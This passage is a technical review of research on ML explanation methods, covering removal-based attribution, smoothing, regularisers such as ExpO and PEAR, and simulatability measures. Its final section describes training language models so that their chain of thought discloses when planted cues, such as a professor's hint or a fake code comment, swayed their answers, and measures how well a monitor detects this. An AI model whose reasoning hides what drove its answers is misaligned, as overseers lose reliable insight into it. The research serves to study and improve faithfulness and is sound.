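Zhang, He and colleagues (2022), in *Trade-off Between Efficiency and Consistency for Removal-based Explanations*, prove a more general result, which they call the impossible trinity. It concerns methods such as LIME and SHAP, which remove parts of an input and observe how the output changes. They treat an explanation as a simple function g that produces an output of its own, for instance by adding up a weight for each word present. The three properties have special meanings:

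- An explanation is *interpretable* if g belongs to a set of simple functions chosen in advance.
- A method is *consistent* if it returns exactly the same g for every input.
- An explanation is *efficient* if g(x) = f(x), meaning that it reproduces the model's output on the input it explains. The term has nothing to do with speed.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the model f is not in the set of simple functions. A consistent method returns a single simple function g for all inputs. If g is also efficient on every input, it agrees with f everywhere, so g and f are the same function. But then f is in the simple set, which contradicts the assumption.

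Zhang and colleagues illustrate inconsistency with a system that recommends 4 units of insulin for a patient with three positive signals, A, B and C. The system gives these signals weights of 1, 1 and 2. The doctor then asks about a patient with only A and B. By the earlier weights, the dose would be 2 units, but the system recommends 3 and now gives A and B weights of 1.5 each.

This example doesn't force a choice, since weights of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 would fit both recommendations, but an example with more cases can. Suppose the system recommends no insulin when no signals are present, 2 units for A alone, 2 for B alone and 3 for A and B together. The single-signal cases fix the weights at 2 and 2, which predict 4 units for A and B together. No set of weights fits all four cases, but an explanation can fit them by adding the term "subtract 1 if A and B are both present".

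The extra term shows that the conflict depends on how complex an explanation may be. If the set of simple functions includes every possible combination of features, it contains every model of this kind and the conflict disappears, but nobody could read the explanation. The network itself is consistent and efficient in this sense.

The theorem's definitions also limit what it shows about the criteria in the ablation studies. It defines consistency as identical explanations, not similar explanations for similar inputs. In removal-based methods, the inputs are the 2ⁿ versions of one text with different words missing, so the theorem does not compare explanations of different texts. Efficiency is a weak form of faithfulness, since many sets of weights can add up to the right output without reflecting how the model computed it. Both properties must hold exactly, so a method fails even if it misses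 the output by only 0.001.

Zhang and colleagues partly address this last problem with a second theorem, which covers methods that divide the inputs into regions and use a separate simple function in each. By the triangle inequality, the sum of the functions' errors and their distances from their average can't be lower than the error of the average function. If one simple function comes close to the model everywhere, the unavoidable conflict is small.

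They also propose methods that allow a little inconsistency. With nine regions per image, the error of these methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was as much as 31.8 times lower than that of Integrated Gradients, a popular attribution method. Part of this improvement comes from allowing more complex explanations, which also include terms for pairs or triples of features. With 16 regions per image, an explanation made of single weights has 17 terms, counting a constant, and one with all pairs and triples has up to 697. On one measure of error on ImageNet, the version limited to pairs scored 0.660, worse than two existing methods that also use pairs (0.430 and 0.474).

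### Complexity against faithfulness in image explanations

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) studies this choice between complexity and faithfulness for heatmaps, which show each pixel's attribution score. Its complexity score, expected frequency, measures how grainy the heatmap is. The score is high if attributions change sharply from pixel to pixel, so it is closer to POE's smoothness than to POE's complexity.

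Mehrpanah and colleagues trace much of the graininess in gradient heatmaps to the network itself. Many image networks use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Its sharp corner lets the network's output change abruptly, and they connect these changes to fine-grained patterns in the gradient. Apparent noise in a heatmap may therefore accurately reflect the model.

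Methods such as SmoothGrad in effect explain a smoother substitute for the network, which produces cleaner heatmaps. Mehrpanah and colleagues define the explanation gap as the squared difference between the network's gradient and the substitute's, which is the same formula as POE's faithfulness loss. The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition.

The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap from the change in expected frequency. On a small ReLU network, the plain gradient had an expected frequency of 0.390 (in scaled units). SmoothGrad lowered it to 0.286, for an estimated gap of 0.104. Grad-CAM, which builds heatmaps from a late layer of the network, lowered it to 0.293, for a gap of 0.097. In both cases the expected frequency and the gap add up to 0.390, as they must for any method that makes the heatmap less grainy. The figures can't show that one method strikes a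 better balance than another, because this trade-off is built into the estimate.

The estimate can also miss serious errors. Turning a heatmap upside down leaves its graininess unchanged, so an explanation that highlighted the wrong half of the image could have an estimated gap of zero. This insensitivity to shifts and rotations makes a low estimated gap weak evidence of faithfulness, although Mehrpanah and colleagues regard it as an advantage.

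Their measurements are more useful for checking a claim by Tadesse and colleagues, who conclude from two example images that SmoothGrad makes explanations more robust but no smoother. Averaged over 1,000 images, SmoothGrad reduced graininess by 27% in the small ReLU network but by only about 6% in ResNet-50. Tadesse and colleagues also used ResNet-50 for their image experiments, so their claim may be roughly right for that network but may not hold for others.

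### When smoothing makes explanations more faithful

The strict conflict in the two-input example comes from defining faithfulness as closeness to the gradient. Under that definition the plain gradient is already perfect, so smoothing can never improve it. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, use a definition under which it can. They change the input by a substantial amount I and check how well the explanation Φ predicts the effect on the output:

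infidelity = average over changes I of (I · Φ(x) − [f(x) − f(x − I)])²

Consider the function f(x) = 2x + 0.1 sin(10x), a straight line with small ripples. Its gradient is 3 at x = 0 and 1 at x ≈ 0.31, as in the two-input example. Lowering x by 1 lowers the output by about 1.95 from the first point and 2.05 from the second. The gradients predict drops of 3 and 1, with squared errors of about 1.11 each. Using 2 as the explanation at both points reduces the squared errors to about 0.003 each. This pair was the least faithful in the earlier table, but here it is far more faithful than the gradients and also perfectly robust.

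Yeh and colleagues prove that smoothing lowers infidelity under certain conditions, which they express with two numbers. C₁ is small if the model's responses vary little between neighbouring inputs compared with the errors of the explanations. C₂ is small if the errors of neighbouring explanations have opposite signs and so cancel when averaged. The infidelity of the smoothed explanation is then at most

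C₂ / (1 − 2√C₁) × the average infidelity of the neighbouring explanations

The theorem allows C₁ up to about 0.71, but the bound is positive only if C₁ is below 0.25, and infidelity can't be negative. For the bound to guarantee an improvement on the neighbours' average, C₂ must also be below 1 − 2√C₁, which is 0.6 when C₁ = 0.04.

A companion theorem bounds max-sensitivity, a measure of stability. The smoothed explanation's sensitivity is at most the average sensitivity of the original explanations at nearby inputs. That average can be higher than the sensitivity at the input itself, so smoothing can raise sensitivity without violating the theorem. For the exponential function, smoothing with δ = 1 raises it by 65%.

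In experiments on images, smoothing usually improved both sensitivity and infidelity. The table lists them in that order, and lower is better for both. MNIST consists of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 of small photographs. Infidelity isn't comparable between rows.

| Images | Gradient | Smoothed gradient | Explanation optimised for infidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.86, 4.12 | 0.23, 1.84 | 0.35, 0.51 |
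| CIFAR-10 | 1.15, 15.99 | 1.15, 13.94 | 0.99, 2.27 |
| ImageNet | 1.16, 0.25 | 0.59, 0.24 | 1.33, 0.04 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that there need not be a trade-off between sensitivity and infidelity. This holds when the smoothed gradient replaces the plain one, because the plain gradient was not on the Pareto front and both measures could improve. But on MNIST and ImageNet, the explanation with the lowest infidelity is more sensitive than the smoothed gradient, so choosing between these two explanations still means choosing between lower infidelity and lower sensitivity.

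A small test with people suggests that improving both scores may still not make an explanation useful. Yeh and colleagues trained one classifier to rely on a picture and another to rely on its caption, then asked 16 people to use the explanations to tell which model relied on which. Smoothing the gradient reduced infidelity from 0.55 to 0.38 but raised people's accuracy only from 47% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. That is a difference of one answer in 32, since each person gave two answers per explanation method. An explanation optimised for low infidelity on this question reached 88%.

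Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, prove that SmoothGrad can make explanations less faithful as it makes them more robust, and report supporting evidence from six explanation methods and four types of network. Much of their disagreement with Yeh and colleagues, who view smoothing more favourably, seems to come from the definitions. According to Tadesse and colleagues, Tan and Tian's measure of faithfulness is equivalent to matching the gradient under common settings, so the unsmoothed gradient already scores perfectly and smoothing can't improve it.

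*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found both effects. Its stabilising method, MeTFA, slightly worsened two standard faithfulness scores for some image explanations but clearly improved the paper's proposed robust versions of those scores. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that robust interpretations should help researchers find faithful ones. The ripple example supports this if the aim is to predict the effect of large changes. But robustness can't be the only test, since an explanation that is the same for every input would pass it.

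Tan and Tian also prove that the robustness of an explanation depends on the robustness of the model, so a robust model gets robust explanations without a trade-off. Likewise, in the two-input example, if training brings the gradients of 3 and 1 closer together, the faithful explanations become more consistent without smoothing.

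## Training the model itself to be easier to explain

Training can remove the conflict between faithfulness and consistency by making the model's gradients equal at similar inputs. This can improve both criteria without reducing accuracy if the removed differences did not improve the model's predictions, but it makes the model less accurate if the model needed them to fit the data. Both outcomes have occurred in experiments on small networks.

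### ExpO: penalising what a simple explanation misses

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, present a method called ExpO (Explanation-based Optimization). It adds a regulariser to the training objective, which is a loss term that restrains the model. A weight γ sets its strength:

total loss = prediction loss + γ × regulariser

The explanations come from methods such as LIME, which fits a simple linear function g to the model f around an input x. Plumb and colleagues grade them on two scores, and lower is better for both:

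fidelity = average over nearby inputs x′ of (g(x′) − f(x′))²

stability = average over nearby inputs x′ of ‖e(x) − e(x′)‖²

Here e(x) is the list of attribution scores for x. Fidelity in this sense is a kind of faithfulness, but it is also close to simulatability, because it measures how well someone with only the explanation could predict the model's outputs on nearby inputs.

Running LIME at every training step would be slow, so the fidelity regulariser uses a faster substitute. For each training input, it samples nearby points, runs the model on them and fits a linear function to the outputs. The penalty is the average squared error of that fit.

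The rippled line from the previous section, f(x) = 2x + 0.1 sin(10x), shows how this training can remove the conflict. Its gradient is 3 at one point and 1 at another nearby. If the sampled points around x = 0 have a standard deviation of 0.5, the best-fitting line is almost exactly 2x and the penalty is about 0.005. Training can reduce the penalty to zero by flattening the ripples. The gradient is then 2 everywhere, so the same explanation is perfectly faithful for every input.

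The stability regulariser is cruder because it penalises the average squared difference between f(x′) and f(x), a change in the model's *output*, whereas the stability score measures a change in the *explanation*. For the rippled line, the penalty is about 1.005, and all but 0.005 of that comes from the slope. But the slope doesn't reduce stability, since a straight line has the same explanation everywhere. The easiest way to lower the penalty is therefore to make the model respond less to its inputs.

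### What ExpO did to fidelity, stability and accuracy

Plumb and colleagues tested the fidelity regulariser on networks with one to five layers that predicted numbers from tabular data. The table compares results from normal and regularised training, averaged over 20 runs. Lower values are better throughout.

| Dataset | Prediction error | Fidelity of LIME | Stability of LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car fuel economy | 0.14 → 0.13 | 0.041 → 0.011 | 0.0011 → 0.0001 |
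| Communities | 0.49 → 0.46 | 0.110 → 0.079 | 0.022 → 0.005 |
| House prices | 0.14 → 0.15 | 0.140 → 0.057 | 0.0047 → 0.0012 |
| Music | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.112 → 0.066 | 0.0110 → 0.0023 |
| Red wine quality | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.0330 → 0.0025 | 0.00130 → 0.00007 |
| Song release year | 0.583 → 0.557 | 0.117 → 0.029 | 0.0368 → 0.0017 |

Stability improved by a larger percentage than fidelity on every dataset, although training targeted only fidelity. Plumb and colleagues also ran MAPLE, an explainer that learns from the data which inputs count as neighbours, on five of these datasets, and both scores improved on all five. This is good evidence that fidelity and stability can improve together when training can change the model.

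The effect of the stability regulariser on fidelity is unknown. Plumb and colleagues used it only on handwritten digits, and they argue that fidelity has no clear meaning for individual pixels. Accuracy was 99% with and without the regulariser, while the stability score of the gradient heatmaps improved from 6.94 to 0.0008. Some of this improvement may come from smaller gradients, which the regulariser encourages. Because the score is a squared distance, dividing every gradient by 93 would produce the same drop without changing the pattern of any heatmap. But the heatmaps also changed visibly, focusing more on particular pen strokes, so smaller gradients are unlikely to explain all of the improvement.

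The fidelity regulariser caused no clear loss in accuracy because Plumb and colleagues chose the weight with the best validation loss for each dataset. They tried six weights, the largest of which gave the regulariser a tenth of the influence of the prediction loss. The results therefore show how far explanations can improve before accuracy suffers. On a breast-cancer dataset, they also raised the weight until accuracy fell to about the level of SENN, a network designed to produce its own explanations. MAPLE's fidelity score improved from 0.039 to 0.0014 (lower is better), compared with 0.014 for SENN, so a designer who accepts lower accuracy can get much better explanations.

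Simplifying a network in a general way had less effect than ExpO. Two standard penalties on large weights left LIME's fidelity score for house prices at 0.13 and 0.12, compared with 0.14 for normal training and 0.057 for ExpO.

A version of the fidelity regulariser that needs less computation varies one randomly chosen feature at a time. It usually improved explanations less than the full regulariser did, and it can't detect interactions between features. For example, the function a × b is a straight line in a when b is fixed, and in b when a is fixed, so the penalty is zero even though no linear function of a and b fits it. In a test on predicting deaths in hospital, accuracy was 83.4% with the full regulariser, 82.0% with the one-feature version and 83.0% with neither.

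ExpO also changes what the model relies on. For one house, LIME gave non-zero scores, after rounding, to all 11 features of the normal model, but to only 7 for a model trained with the regulariser that needs less computation. The score with the largest magnitude went from −0.4 to −0.5 and belonged to a different feature. The fidelity score improved from 1.15 to 0.02, but the two scores are for explanations of different models.

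In a workshop paper with the same title, Plumb, Al-Shedivat and colleagues (2019) sketch a proof that good fidelity on training inputs carries over to new ones. The proof uses a form of Hoeffding's inequality that requires the model to be fixed before the data are drawn, but ExpO fits the model to those same inputs. The scores on unseen data are therefore stronger evidence that fidelity carries over.

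*Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) takes a related approach with text classifiers, combining training for robustness with training guided by explanations. It reports better sufficiency and comprehensiveness for five attribution methods in most settings, but comprehensiveness fell for attention and Integrated Gradients on some datasets.

### People who preferred the erratic model

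Plumb and colleagues also tested whether better scores made explanations more useful to people. They recruited 60 participants online and showed each one two house-price models side by side, one trained normally and one with ExpO. Participants tried to move the predicted price into a target range by changing one feature at a time. They saw an explanation of how much each change should move the price, but not the features' names, so they couldn't use what they knew about houses.

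Plumb and colleagues excluded six people with extremely long rounds. The remaining 54 participants needed 8.00 steps on average with the ExpO model and 11.45 with the normal one. Of these participants, 28 found the ExpO model's explanations more useful, 11 preferred the normal model's and 15 had no preference. When asked which explanations better matched how the price changed, 26 chose the ExpO model's, 11 the normal model's and 17 had no preference.

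Most participants who preferred the normal model said it let them reach the target quickly. Plumb and colleagues think they benefited from its unfaithful explanations, because a change that the explanation implied would move the price slightly could move it straight into the target range. Unfaithful explanations could be useful to these participants because the task rewarded reaching the target rather than understanding the model.

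The study doesn't fully separate the effect of the explanations from the effect of the models. A smoother model may be easier to steer even without an explanation, which could account for some of the 3.45 steps saved. A software agent that chose changes from the explanations alone also did better with the ExpO model. This rules out learning during the experiment as the cause, but the agent steered the same two models, so the difference between them could still have contributed.

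### Training explanation methods to agree

The frequent disagreement between attribution methods leaves a user with little reason to trust any of them. Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, train the model so that the methods agree. Their method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), uses this loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × disagreement

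disagreement = 1 − [μ × rank correlation + (1 − μ) × ordinary correlation]

The published formula adds the correlations instead of subtracting them, which would reward disagreement, so this is presumably a slip.

The correlations compare the plain gradient with Integrated Gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. The two match if the gradient is constant along the path, so the loss pushes the model towards being linear, as ExpO does. But ExpO encourages linearity only near each input, while PEAR can encourage it over a much longer distance.

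Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on three tabular datasets, each with six or seven features. On California Housing, setting λ to 0.5 raised the share of feature pairs that the two methods ranked in the same order from 87% to 96%. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the loss doesn't include, rose from 56% to 79%.

The table gives test accuracy in per cent with μ = 0.75, the setting used in most experiments. The last column shows how much of the ordinary network's lead over a linear model disappears at λ = 0.5.

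| Dataset | Linear model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Lead lost at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.3 | 79.0 | 77.9 | 1% |
| California Housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.6 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 51% |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.5 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 15% |

Schwarzschild and colleagues count a loss of accuracy as acceptable if the network still beats the linear model. That is a sensible but low minimum. On California Housing, the network loses half of its rather small lead in exchange for explanations that agree more often, while anyone can read the linear model directly, without an explainer.

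### Why the loss uses two correlations

Ordinary correlation compares the scores themselves, so one very large score can hide disagreement about the rest. In an invented example, two methods give four features scores of (10, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3) and (10, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1). The methods put the last three features in opposite orders, but the ordinary correlation is still 0.999, while the rank correlation is 0.2.

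Rank correlation has the opposite weakness, because PEAR ranks features by the size of their scores and ignores the sign. If two explanation methods give scores of (1, 2, 3) and (1, 2, −3), their rank correlation is 1, even though they disagree about whether the most important feature raises or lowers the output. The ordinary correlation between these scores is −0.76.

In the ablation, Schwarzschild and colleagues compared the mixture with each correlation alone. They report that μ = 0.75 gave the best balance of agreement and accuracy in their main example, but that the best value varied between datasets and measures of agreement. The accuracy figures vary a good deal too. At λ = 0.5:

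| Dataset | Ordinary correlation only | Mixture (μ = 0.75) | Rank correlation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.5% | 79.0% | 79.2% |
| California Housing | 80.3% | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Electricity | 81.5% | 80.1% | 79.6% |

Using ordinary correlation alone doesn't reduce accuracy on Electricity, but on California Housing it makes the network less accurate than the linear model, which scores 81.5%. A designer couldn't predict this from the loss alone and would have to test several mixtures on their own data.

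### Does agreement show that explanations are faithful?

If two methods give different answers to the same question about a model, at least one of them is wrong. Both may also make the same mistake, so agreement doesn't show that either is right. Agreement is even weaker evidence after the model has been trained to increase it, because two methods that always ranked the features in the same arbitrary order would also agree perfectly.

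Schwarzschild and colleagues tested for this kind of failure by adding as many random features as there were real ones and retraining. Faithful explanations should give the random features almost no importance. They counted how often at least one random feature ranked among the top five, using six explanation methods on three datasets. Consensus training lowered that frequency in 12 of the 18 combinations of method and dataset, left it unchanged in one and raised it in five.

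Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that consensus training does not corrupt the explanations, which is fair overall. However, all five increases occurred on California Housing, where SHAP's share rose from 8.7% to 20.4%. At the other extreme, SmoothGrad's share on Bank Marketing fell from 43.1% to 0.1%. The test can detect explanations that have become meaningless, but it can't show whether the real features are in the right order. Schwarzschild and colleagues did not measure comprehensiveness or sufficiency.

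They also checked whether agreement was simply a by-product of the model becoming more linear. Increasing λ did make the networks more nearly linear. Weight decay, a standard technique that keeps a network's weights small, did too, but it barely improved agreement. As with ExpO, encouraging simplicity in general was not enough.

*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) compared explanations from different models that were about equally accurate on the same data. When the explanations agreed more across models, they also tended to match the process that generated the data more closely. This makes agreement between models useful for learning about the data, but a faithful explanation has to describe the model itself, including its mistakes.

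### Searching for architectures whose explainers agree

A designer can also train many networks and pick one whose explainers already agree, which requires no added loss term. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein (2025), in *Tuning for Trustworthiness*, searched over the width of a small network, its training time and five other settings. They judged each candidate by its error in predicting Californian house prices and by the average rank correlation between three attribution methods. One search ignored agreement, a second gave it the same weight as error, and a third combined the two after setting a minimum standard for each.

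| Measure | Error only | Equal weights | Minimum standards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement, validation data | 0.524 | 0.984 | 0.984 |
| Agreement, test data | 0.826 | 1.0 | 0.984 |
| Error, validation data | 0.269 | 0.286 | 0.267 |
| Error, test data | 0.266 | 0.359 | 0.346 |

On the validation data, which guided the search, accounting for agreement seemed to increase error very little. On the test data, error was 35% and 30% higher than in the search that ignored agreement. These figures describe one winning network per search, so the exact increase is uncertain, but they suggest that a trade-off should not be judged on the data used to choose the model.

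The agreement scores are also coarse, because Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein average each method's explanations over all inputs before comparing them, which leaves one ranking of eight features per method. A score of 0.984 results when two methods agree completely and the third swaps two neighbouring features. Averaging also hides disagreements about individual houses when they cancel out.

High agreement can be a sign that a network has learned little. In a sample of 100 configurations, every network with an error above 0.5 had an agreement of at least 0.75, while the most accurate network had an agreement of only about 0.35. The networks selected in the two searches for agreement trained for 64 and 128 passes through the data, while the one selected in the search on error alone trained for 512. Size had no clear effect, since the widest layers of the three selected networks had 256,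 1,024 and 32 units. Hinterleitner and Bartz-Beielstein stress that agreement does not measure whether explanations are correct.

### Changing the heatmap or changing the training images

Another kind of training specifies which evidence the model should use. Dembinsky and colleagues tested whether this changes the model's behaviour or only its explanations. They pasted pictures of clothes onto photographs and trained networks to name the item. In 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images, a shortcut also indicated the class. The shortcut was a coloured square, the type of background or a tint over the whole picture. One set of test images had random shortcuts, so a network that relied on them did badly.

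They compared four objectives, each of which used the item's outline as the correct rationale:

- *Sufficiency* also trains the network on images that show only the item. It is an objective here, not the faithfulness measure of the same name.
- *Uncertainty* covers the item and trains the network to give every class the same probability.
- *Invariance* penalises the share of the gradient heatmap that falls outside the item.
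- *Alignment* penalises any mismatch between the heatmap and the item's outline.

The first two change the training images, while the last two act on the heatmap. The table shows the largest average gains, in percentage points, that Dembinsky and colleagues report for each type of objective on ResNet18, a small image classifier.

| Objective | Accuracy with random shortcuts | Share of the heatmap on the item | Faithfulness |
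|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Best, up to +4.8 | Modest gains | Often lower |
| Invariance and alignment | At most +1.6 | Best, up to +14 | Higher in some cases, mainly for gradient methods |

Uncertainty rarely improved accuracy and had no consistent effect on the heatmaps. Results for a large vision transformer were similar overall, except that its faithfulness scores improved more often.

Dembinsky and colleagues say they chose the best of five weights for each objective by accuracy on the test images with random shortcuts. This makes the accuracy gains look somewhat larger than they are, so small gains need some caution. The gap between 4.8 and 1.6 points is still informative because both types of objective had this advantage.

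Sufficiency worked best when the shortcut was separate from the item, as with the coloured square, because blanking out everything except the item removes the shortcut and keeps the evidence. The gains were smaller with a tint, which also covers the item and so can't be removed by blanking out the background.

The heatmap objectives probably did less for accuracy because a gradient measures only the response to tiny changes. A network can depend on whether a square is present but barely react to a slight change in its colour, so training can move the heatmap onto the item while the network keeps using the square. The results for other explanation methods fit this account. Heatmaps from SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which are also based on gradients, moved onto the item similarly. LIME, SHAP and a method that hides patches of the image all make larger changes to the image, and their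 heatmaps moved less.

To measure faithfulness, Dembinsky and colleagues removed parts of the image in order of importance score, first from highest to lowest and then from lowest to highest, and checked when the predicted class changed. They gave earlier changes more weight, so a change halfway through counted about an eighth as much as one at the start. The effects followed no clear pattern across shortcuts, networks and explanation methods. When the background matched the class in 95% of images, training for sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate on images with random shortcuts and more reliant on the item, but faithfulness fell for all six explanation methods.

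The same thing happened when Dembinsky and colleagues combined all four objectives to reduce the network's reliance on a coloured square that matched the class in 95% of images. The network relied more on the item and its heatmaps moved onto the item, but they became less faithful. The researchers suggest that the heatmaps changed more than the network's behaviour did, and so understated how much it still used the square. The ordinary network could score well on faithfulness despite using the wrong evidence, because its heatmaps pointed at the square. Faithfulness can therefore fall even when the model improves.

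When Akter and colleagues used consistency training on brain scans, the share of heatmaps whose brightest point lay inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, but faithfulness did not clearly improve. Earlier research had found that a model can identify the type of tumour in these scans from the parts of the image outside it. A heatmap that moves onto the tumour may therefore look better to a doctor and still leave out some of the evidence the model uses.

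### What a more explainable model gives up

Training a model to be easier to explain can reduce its accuracy by several points or not at all. ExpO's fidelity regulariser barely reduced accuracy when its weight was chosen for accuracy, PEAR reduced it by up to 2.4 points with its usual mixture, and IvRA's consistency loss reduced it by 6 to 10 points. The models and tasks differ, so this is not a ranking of methods, but it shows that a large drop in accuracy isn't inevitable.

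All these models give up some freedom to respond differently to inputs that are close together. SENN restricts the network's structure. ExpO and PEAR let the designer choose almost any network, but the trained model is still closer to linear than it would otherwise have been. On handwritten digits, Plumb and colleagues put SENN's accuracy at roughly 97%, compared with 99% for ExpO.

Whether that matters depends on the data. Flattening the ripples in the earlier example does no harm if they are noise, and it may improve predictions on new inputs. But the data may also contain a real cut-off, such as an income below which a bank refuses every loan. The output of a model that has learned this rule jumps from 0 to 1 at the cut-off, and no straight line fits the jump. ExpO's fidelity penalty there would be about 0.09 however widely it samples, or 18 times the penalty for the ripples. The penalty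 depends only on the shape of the function, so the regulariser discourages the real rule more strongly than the noise, and only the prediction loss counteracts this. If the rule gets blurred, the errors will fall mainly on applicants close to the cut-off, and average accuracy may hardly change.

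## Language models that explain themselves in words

The explanations discussed so far consist of scores, words or sentences taken from the input. A language model can also explain an answer in its own words, either in a chain of thought before the answer or in a justification after it. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency don't apply directly to such text, because it may contain words that aren't in the input. Many researchers measure simulatability instead, and some define faithfulness as simulatability. Under that definition, no experiment can show a trade-off between the two.

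### When the explanation gives away the answer

An observer who reads "so the answer is exhaustion" in a model's explanation can match the model's answer without learning anything about the model. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) call this label leakage in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*. They don't treat it as a fault in itself, because good explanations often leak the answer. Their observer, the language model T5, could recover the answer from human-written explanations alone for about 85% of commonsense questions and 97% of SNLI examples.

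Their correction has the observer predict the model's answer three times: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. An explanation counts as leaking if the second prediction is right. The score is then:

gain = (accuracy with input and explanation) − (accuracy with input alone)

LAS = ½ × (gain on leaking explanations + gain on non-leaking explanations)

Suppose that 90 of 100 explanations leak. On those 90, the observer is right 63 times from the input alone and 90 times with the explanation, a gain of 30 percentage points. On the other 10, the observer is right 7 times from the input alone and 5 times with the explanation, a loss of 20 points. The overall gain across all 100 is 25 points, but the LAS is only 5 because it averages the two groups' changes with equal weight, regardless of group size.

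The difference can be large. The observer predicted 93.7% of one T5 model's SNLI answers when given the model's explanations, yet the LAS was −15.8 because the explanations that didn't leak the answer tended to mislead the observer. Human-written explanations had an LAS of 4.3 on SNLI and 14.7 on the commonsense questions.

Hase and colleagues also trained models for this kind of simulatability. They added a third loss to the usual ones for answering correctly and imitating human explanations:

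explanation loss = −α log p(answer | input, explanation) + (1 − α) log p(answer | explanation)

The first term rewards explanations that help the observer, and the second penalises those that give away the answer by themselves. Gradients can't pass through the choice of each word, so Hase and colleagues tried both a smooth approximation and REINFORCE. The table shows LAS with 95% confidence intervals.

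| Model | Dataset | No simulatability training | Smooth approximation | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains without seeing its answer | SNLI | −15.8 ± 1.8 | −10.1 ± 1.7 | −10.8 ± 1.5 |
| | Commonsense | −7.1 ± 3.6 | −6.3 ± 3.3 | −5.0 ± 3.6 |
| Explains an answer it has chosen | SNLI | 4.3 ± 4.1 | 3.0 ± 4.7 | −0.6 ± 0.5 |
| | Commonsense | −1.3 ± 4.0 | 3.1 ± 3.8 | −9.2 ± 3.0 |

With the smooth approximation, only the first of the four changes was statistically significant, and those explanations still misled the observer on balance. Training with REINFORCE was unstable. Accuracy did not change significantly, although the largest drop was 3.4 points. Apart from simulatability, Hase and colleagues measured only accuracy and similarity to human explanations, so the experiment does not show how training affected consistency.

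When Hase and colleagues asked people to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation leaked the answer, so human ratings would not have been a good substitute for LAS.

### Counterfactual Simulation Training

Six years later, Peter Hase and Christopher Potts trained much larger models and gave the observer a harder task. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, the observer already knows the model's answer to one question and has to predict its answer to a changed version, the counterfactual input. Restating the first answer is no help, which removes the simplest kind of leakage. The method has five steps:

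1. Hase and Potts create pairs of inputs. In some experiments, the first input contains a cue, such as a note that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B, and the second is the same question without the cue. In others, a language model writes a related question, for instance by changing "most" to "least".
2. The model under training answers both questions, writing a chain of thought before each answer.
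3. Another language model, the simulator, reads the first question with its reasoning and answer, then predicts the answer to the second. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also predicts without the reasoning, for comparison.
4. If the reasoning fails, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it, for example to admit that the cue decided the answer. The copy has ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
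5. The model trains on the successful texts as positive examples and the failed ones as negative examples. The cycle from step 2 then repeats, for up to six rounds.

The training objective is:

loss = −R log p(good text and answer) − 0.4 × R log(1 − p(bad text and answer) + ε)

Here p is the probability that the model produces that text and answer, and ε keeps the logarithm finite. As written, the second term would have almost no effect, because any particular text of a hundred words is extremely improbable, so the penalty presumably applies word by word.

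The weight R is 5 when the reasoning made the difference between a right and a wrong prediction. Raising it further also teaches the model to follow cues, because it gives more weight to examples where the simulator would be wrong without the reasoning, and in the cue experiments these are usually examples where the cue changed the answer. Hase and Potts found that a weight of 5 kept the influence of cues roughly constant in large models.

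### What the training improved

The largest benefit was in detecting reliance on cues. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the score on the exam questions of MMLU rose by about 35 points. The abstract calls these accuracy points, but the measure is a G-mean:

G-mean = √(share of cue-driven answers detected × share of other answers correctly cleared)

G-mean is a better choice than accuracy when one outcome is much more common than the other. The training cues changed 35% of the model's answers, so a monitor that never reported any influence would be right 65% of the time, but its G-mean would be zero.

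On four other sets of questions, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. For SNLI, Hase and Potts report that the share of cue-driven answers detected rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. Those rates imply a G-mean rise of at least 57 points, more than the largest gain they report, so the rates and the gains may come from different runs, though both show a very large improvement.

On general counterfactuals, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and the increase did not always come from seeing the reasoning. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on questions about justice. On everyday ethics and law, the simulator improved just as much without the reasoning, because the model's answers had become easier to predict. There was no gain on MMLU.

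A further experiment by Hase and Potts suggests why general questions are harder. They moved the cue from the first question to the second, so the model had to describe in advance how a cue would affect it. With six possible cues, it could only guess which one to mention. A short explanation can't cover every possible change to the question, so its simulatability depends heavily on which changes the test includes.

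Training also failed to generalise for cues against an answer, such as a fake code comment marking an option as incorrect. With Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba, the G-mean rose from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer but only from 53% to 57% for cues against one. The model learned its training examples with cues against an answer perfectly, so the problem was applying them to new questions. Hase and Potts connect this to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly.

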